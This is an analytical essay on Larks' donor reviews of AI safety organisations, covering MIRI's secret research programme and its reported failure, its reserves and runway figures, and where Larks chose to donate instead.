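On December 21, 2020, eight months after it announced its largest grant, MIRI reported that the programme had not worked. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the trouble was that the work was too slow, since Soares believed that researchers had to solve the alignment problem before someone built very powerful AI. Even a promising line of work could therefore take too long to be worth pursuing.

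Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed to try to rescue the programme or to explore new ideas. Larks wrote a year later that most of the engineers had left. The announcement covered only part of MIRI's research, and work on agent foundations continued. MIRI was no more hopeful about other organisations' approaches than before.

The news that MIRI's secret programme had failed came too late for Larks' 2020 review. He added a note on December 25 saying he had not had time to absorb it and leaving readers to judge for themselves. In 2021 he wrote that he had never given MIRI much credit for the programme, so its failure did not significantly change his opinion.

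This was consistent with Larks' method. The secret programme had added to MIRI's budget but almost nothing to the output he could count, so he had in effect treated it as a failure since 2018. Donors who followed his reasoning had not paid for results that never arrived, which is a point in favour of his caution.

For someone who expected the programme to be a long shot, its failure is weak evidence that it was a bad bet when MIRI made it. Suppose that well-chosen projects of this kind fail 80% of the time and badly chosen ones fail 98% of the time. A donor who began with even odds between the two should, after a failure, still think there is a 45% chance that the project was well chosen.

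The announcement is also evidence against the darkest of Larks' explanations, that MIRI used secrecy to deceive its donors. MIRI described the failure plainly and held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. A deceptive organisation could have kept reporting steady progress, and nobody outside could have contradicted it. The departure of so many engineers would have raised questions anyway, so MIRI may not have had a completely free choice, but it could have given a much vaguer explanation.

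Self-deception is harder to rule out. MIRI's leaders abandoned the work after about four years, which people who merely enjoyed having secrets might never have done. But they had begun with high hopes, and an outsider cannot tell whether a good critic would have talked them out of the project in 2018. The lack of outside criticism may be how the policy harmed MIRI most. Soares had listed outside feedback among the things MIRI would lose, and in 2020 he could not say whether the theory itself was at fault, the kind of question outside experts might have helped to answer.

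Secrecy also made the failure less useful to other researchers. When a published project fails, they can learn which ideas to avoid or spot a mistake that is easy to fix. MIRI described its aims in general terms but not what it had tried, so another group could spend years repeating the same work.

### What outsiders can assess now

MIRI now does far more of its work in public, mainly because it does different work. MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning people about the race to build AI far more capable than humans. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller. MIRI's governance team has published a research agenda, several papers and a draft international agreement to halt the race. In 2026 MIRI released a memo on the Chinese government's statements about cooperation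 on AI, and started a channel for news and analysis.

A donor can read all of this, but its value depends on whether it changes what governments and companies do. Larks gave outreach little credit because such effects are hard to judge, and the same difficulty now applies to most of MIRI's work. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. It reported that members of Congress had found the book valuable and that some people in government and at think tanks had praised the governance team's work, but it did not name them.

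Some of MIRI's research is still not public. In 2025, MIRI mentioned that it supported a small amount of in-house alignment research but did not describe it. Its published budget projection for 2026 counted most of its governance work as research, so donors cannot work out how much would go to alignment.

In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. The reader suggested that for any project too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent, the general type of work and whether it was continuing. This is a sensible compromise that Larks had not considered. It would let donors see how much they were being asked to take on trust, though not whether the work was good, and reporting hours is very unlikely to endanger anyone.

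A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. Fear of helping to build dangerous AI was not the reason. The employee said donors who wanted to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. The employee considered agent foundations and the book clear successes, and called a research push in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. This push was probably the programme that began in 2017, although the dates do not match. When asked how past projects might help outsiders judge future ones, the employee could offer little, because MIRI intended to try things it had never done before.

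This answer is franker than donors usually get, but it gives a different reason for secrecy. In 2018 MIRI asked donors to accept secrecy because openness might be dangerous, and Larks took that seriously. Wanting flexibility is a much more ordinary reason, which most charities could give.

Large donors have continued to support MIRI. MIRI reported $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). It did not say why either donor gave or what they had seen of its work, so a small donor can learn even less from these gifts than from Open Philanthropy's grants.

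## Budgets, reserves and the advice to donors

Even under its nondisclosure policy, MIRI told Larks how much it had spent, planned to spend and held in reserve. Donors could therefore judge whether MIRI needed money without knowing what research the money funded.

| Review | Spending | Planned budget | Cash and pledges | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.65m in 2015, $1.75m in 2016 | – | – | – |
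| 2017 | About $1.9m in 2017 | $3.5m for 2019 | – | – |
| 2018 | – | $4.8m for 2019 | About $7.2m (implied) | About 1.5 years |
| 2019 | $3.75m in 2018, $6.0m in 2019 | $6.8m for 2020 | $9.35m | 1.4 years |
| 2020 | $7.5m in 2020 | $6.5m for 2021 | $13.38m | 2.1 years |
| 2021 | Similar to 2020 | About $6m for 2022 | About $30m | 5.2 years |

The last column gives runway in years, which is Larks' measure of urgency. It equals *H*/*B*, where *H* is an organization's cash and pledged funding and *B* is its budget for the coming year. For MIRI in 2019 this is 9.35/6.8, or about 1.4 years. The rounded figures for 2021 give 30/6, or 5.0 years, so Larks' 5.2 presumably comes from more exact amounts. The jump that year followed large gifts of cryptocurrency.

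The 1.5-year runway in the 2018 review was MIRI's own estimate. Larks' formula that year also subtracted from the budget any funding already committed for the coming year, which makes a runway look longer. He dropped that step in 2019.

He called the calculation "very naïve". One problem is that MIRI spent more than it had planned in both 2019 and 2020. At the rate it actually spent, its reserves would have lasted about 1.2 years from the end of 2018 and about 1.25 years from the end of 2019. Part of the extra spending in 2020 was on places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and work together during the pandemic. The calculation also assumes that no new money arrives. MIRI spent $7.5 million in 2020 and still ended the year with $4 million more than it started with, so it must have received or been promised about $11.5 million.

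### Disputes over reserves and staff costs

Larks accepted that a charity needs some reserves, because without them one bad year of fundraising could close an organisation that would be expensive to rebuild. But he thought donors had two good reasons to object to large reserves. The money could fund research now, at that charity or another. And a charity with years of funding no longer has to convince donors that its work is valuable, so it is more likely to "go rogue".

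In 2018 Larks also considered what would happen if donors wanted charities to hold smaller reserves than the charities thought safe. A cautious charity might cut its activities to make its money last. Donors would then decide that it needed even smaller reserves, and so on until it had no budget and the money went to groups that turned donations into research faster. He saw this as a benefit. His argument does not account for the work that would be lost if a charity abandoned half-finished research. That loss could be large for a group like MIRI, whose projects take years.

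Larks was therefore sceptical of charities that sought donations to build more than a year's reserves. A commenter replied that a charity with one big fundraiser a year would come close to bankruptcy every year under this rule, whereas eighteen months of reserves would give it six months to recover from a bad fundraiser. Larks answered that he asked for these figures in December, just before most donors gave, so a charity with a year's reserves could raise nothing until the next December and still be rescued by donors then. But he conceded that this was rather unfair, since it meant waiting for other December donors to step in first. In the 2019 review he raised his limit to about eighteen months.

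Two commenters on that review gave reasons to allow still larger reserves. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) worried that short reserves would put off senior researchers with families and mortgages, because nobody can guarantee next year's donations. Another commenter argued that a charity close to running out of money will favour work that looks impressive quickly, and that one which refuses is less likely to survive. This is a strong argument for letting MIRI hold large reserves, since its research rarely has an immediate use. It is less persuasive once an organisation stops publishing, because large reserves then remove one of the few remaining ways for outsiders to hold it to account.

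Readers also asked where MIRI's money went. In 2019 a commenter divided $6 million by 18 staff and thought the result, about $333,000 each, seemed high. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that MIRI had 30 staff and had roughly doubled in size since 2017, which explained most of the rise in spending. Dividing by 30 gives $200,000. But eight of the 30 had joined during 2019, around the middle of the year on average, so it is fairer to divide by the year's average of about 26 staff, which gives roughly $230,000.

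Salaries were much lower than that, because MIRI also paid for things like rent, insurance and legal work. The commenter first estimated average pay for 2020 at $182,000, but this included money for future hires, interns and contractors. After correcting for them, the commenter arrived at about $142,000, which the chief operating officer agreed was a reasonably good estimate. Pay at that level is hardly extravagant for researchers and engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, contrary to the charge that MIRI paid its staff too much.

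### Where Larks gave his own money

Larks ended his reviews by stating where he would donate. He wrote this part in rot13, a code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet, because he wanted readers to make up their own minds before they saw his decision.

In 2016 Larks chose to give to both MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more for MIRI, and a smaller amount to GCRI. He preferred MIRI mainly because he thought nobody else would do its work. Lower cost was not the reason, since MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year and FHI about $1.4 million.

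In 2017 Larks planned significant donations to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a group that studies questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. He chose MIRI even though it had produced less that year and had received a large new grant from Open Philanthropy.

In 2018 Larks wrote that he had donated to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and hard to replace, but that after its new policy he could not "in good faith" do so again "given their lack of disclosure". He added that MIRI had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation except perhaps FHI. His 2019 decision repeated most of this word for word. It still mentioned the large budget but not the reserves.

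In 2018 Larks donated to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and to GCRI. He had just reviewed CHAI in detail for the first time, and the quality and quantity of its research impressed him. He also thought it had more use for donations than FHI, where a donor had to fund a researcher's whole contract in advance. He thought GCRI might have produced as much as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, on a much smaller budget.

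Larks also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, without requiring them to apply or promise anything. This took his preference for past results about as far as it could go, since he would see the work before paying.

In 2019 Larks again chose CHAI and GCRI, and added Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund. Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into smaller ones. He had been torn about it the year before, but now saw it and CHAI as two of the few places where a small donor could directly fund technical safety research.

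The Long-Term Future Fund gives donors' money to projects its managers choose. Larks had been sceptical of it because it made few grants, mostly to large organisations that donors could assess for themselves. By 2019 it had four managers and supported many small projects that he could not have found or funded on his own. He did not agree with every grant, but he was willing to let the managers choose for him because they published their reasons. He praised one of them, Oliver Habryka, for being especially open.

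Larks was more patient with GCRI than with MIRI. GCRI had meant to expand in 2019, but its output had fallen. Larks donated anyway, in case this was only bad timing, and said he would want to see more the next year. The difference in treatment is reasonable because GCRI had spent about $250,000, and donors could check a year later whether the delayed papers had appeared. MIRI had spent 24 times as much, and donors might learn nothing by waiting a year.

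### Whether MIRI's finances alone would have ruled out a gift

Larks decided against donating to MIRI because it was secretive and because it had enough money. If secrecy was the obstacle, MIRI could have regained his support by publishing more, or perhaps by showing its work to someone he trusted, but publishing would have made no difference if the obstacle was its finances.

Larks sometimes passed over an organisation because it did not need his money. In 2019 he counted FHI's research among the best in the field, but he was not convinced FHI had much need for more funding. In 2018 he decided against AI Impacts partly because it could already afford its plans for the next year.

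In 2018 MIRI had eighteen months of reserves, which was more than the one year Larks then considered enough, but no more than the amount he soon came to accept. Donors also had a financial reason to give, because a matching scheme called Double Up Drive was offering to add to donations to MIRI, and Larks thought the extra money might really depend on what donors gave.

Reserves do not explain why Larks gave to CHAI but not MIRI in 2019. CHAI held about $4.65 million and planned to spend $2.15 million, a runway of 2.2 years. Larks noted that this might make its need less urgent, but gave anyway because there were so few chances to fund technical safety research. MIRI had a shorter runway of 1.4 years, and he considered its work harder to replace, so its reserves should not have ruled it out. His mild preference for organisations outside the Bay Area cannot explain the choice either, since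 both were in Berkeley.

MIRI's budget was about three times CHAI's. A large budget makes an extra donation less valuable if the organisation has already funded its best projects, and Larks could not find out whether MIRI had. MIRI's spending rose to about 3.4 times its 2016 level by 2019, so it would have needed 3.4 times the output to keep the same average output per dollar. Donors could see the spending but not most of the output, so the budget counted against MIRI partly because of its secrecy.

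Open Philanthropy preferred to pay only part of a charity's budget, and some charities argued that this worked like a matching scheme. If it insists on paying a fixed share *s* of the total, each dollar from other donors brings in another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from Open Philanthropy. That is $1 if it pays half and $1.50 if it pays 60%, roughly its share of MIRI's budget in 2020. But if it decides on a sum in advance, as it did with its grants to MIRI, an extra donation may bring in nothing more. Larks disliked the policy either way, because he thought it made charities spend money on fundraising and donors spend time on research, and might leave good projects without funds.

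On balance, secrecy was the deciding reason Larks did not give to MIRI in 2018 and 2019. Based on its finances alone, Larks would probably still have given something, though perhaps less than before. By 2021 the finances were reason enough not to give, because MIRI had more than three times the reserves Larks thought a charity should need. Even a donor who had read and admired all of its private research could reasonably have given elsewhere.

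### Influence and successors

The reviews were popular. At the start of 2018 the Effective Altruism Newsletter recommended Larks' latest review and described an earlier one as the Effective Altruism Forum's most upvoted post ever. A commenter put the 2016 review in joint first place. Giving Compass, a website for donors, reprinted part of Larks' 2017 conclusions, including his remarks on MIRI, but ended the extract just before his coded decision.

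The 2018 review won an EA Forum Prize. The prize announcement commended Larks for suggesting how to read such a long post, disclosing his background and hiding his conclusions, all of which helped readers who might disagree with him. The director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk responded to the review by listing fourteen publications that Larks had left out, and MIRI's chief operating officer answered questions about costs the following year.

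All this shows that people valued the reviews, but not that the reviews changed how they donated. One LessWrong reader recommended the format to anyone who wanted an overview of MIRI's and FHI's papers, whether or not they were donors.

The best evidence of influence on donors comes from a few comments. In 2019 a reader wrote that the review would inform their donations, but that they had already been likely to give to some of the organisations Larks favoured. A reader of the 2017 review said that posts like it, timed for the giving season, affected their donations more than a year-round blog would. Another reader gave to MIRI in 2017, as Larks did, but because of their own good experience working there. People who read a review and ignored its advice had little reason to comment, so these remarks may exaggerate the reviews' effect.

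It is also hard to tell whether Larks cost MIRI any donations. Some donors complained about its secrecy in 2019, a year after Larks did, but the objection is obvious enough that they could have thought of it themselves.

In 2019 a commenter suggested that if Larks ever stopped, the *Alignment Newsletter*'s writers, who regularly summarised new research, might know someone who could take over. A later series, the "shallow reviews" of AI safety, does some of the same work. Published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, it groups research by agenda instead of by organisation. For each agenda it describes the basic idea and lists some of the people involved and their recent work. It does not weigh each organisation's output against its budget or advise donors where to give.
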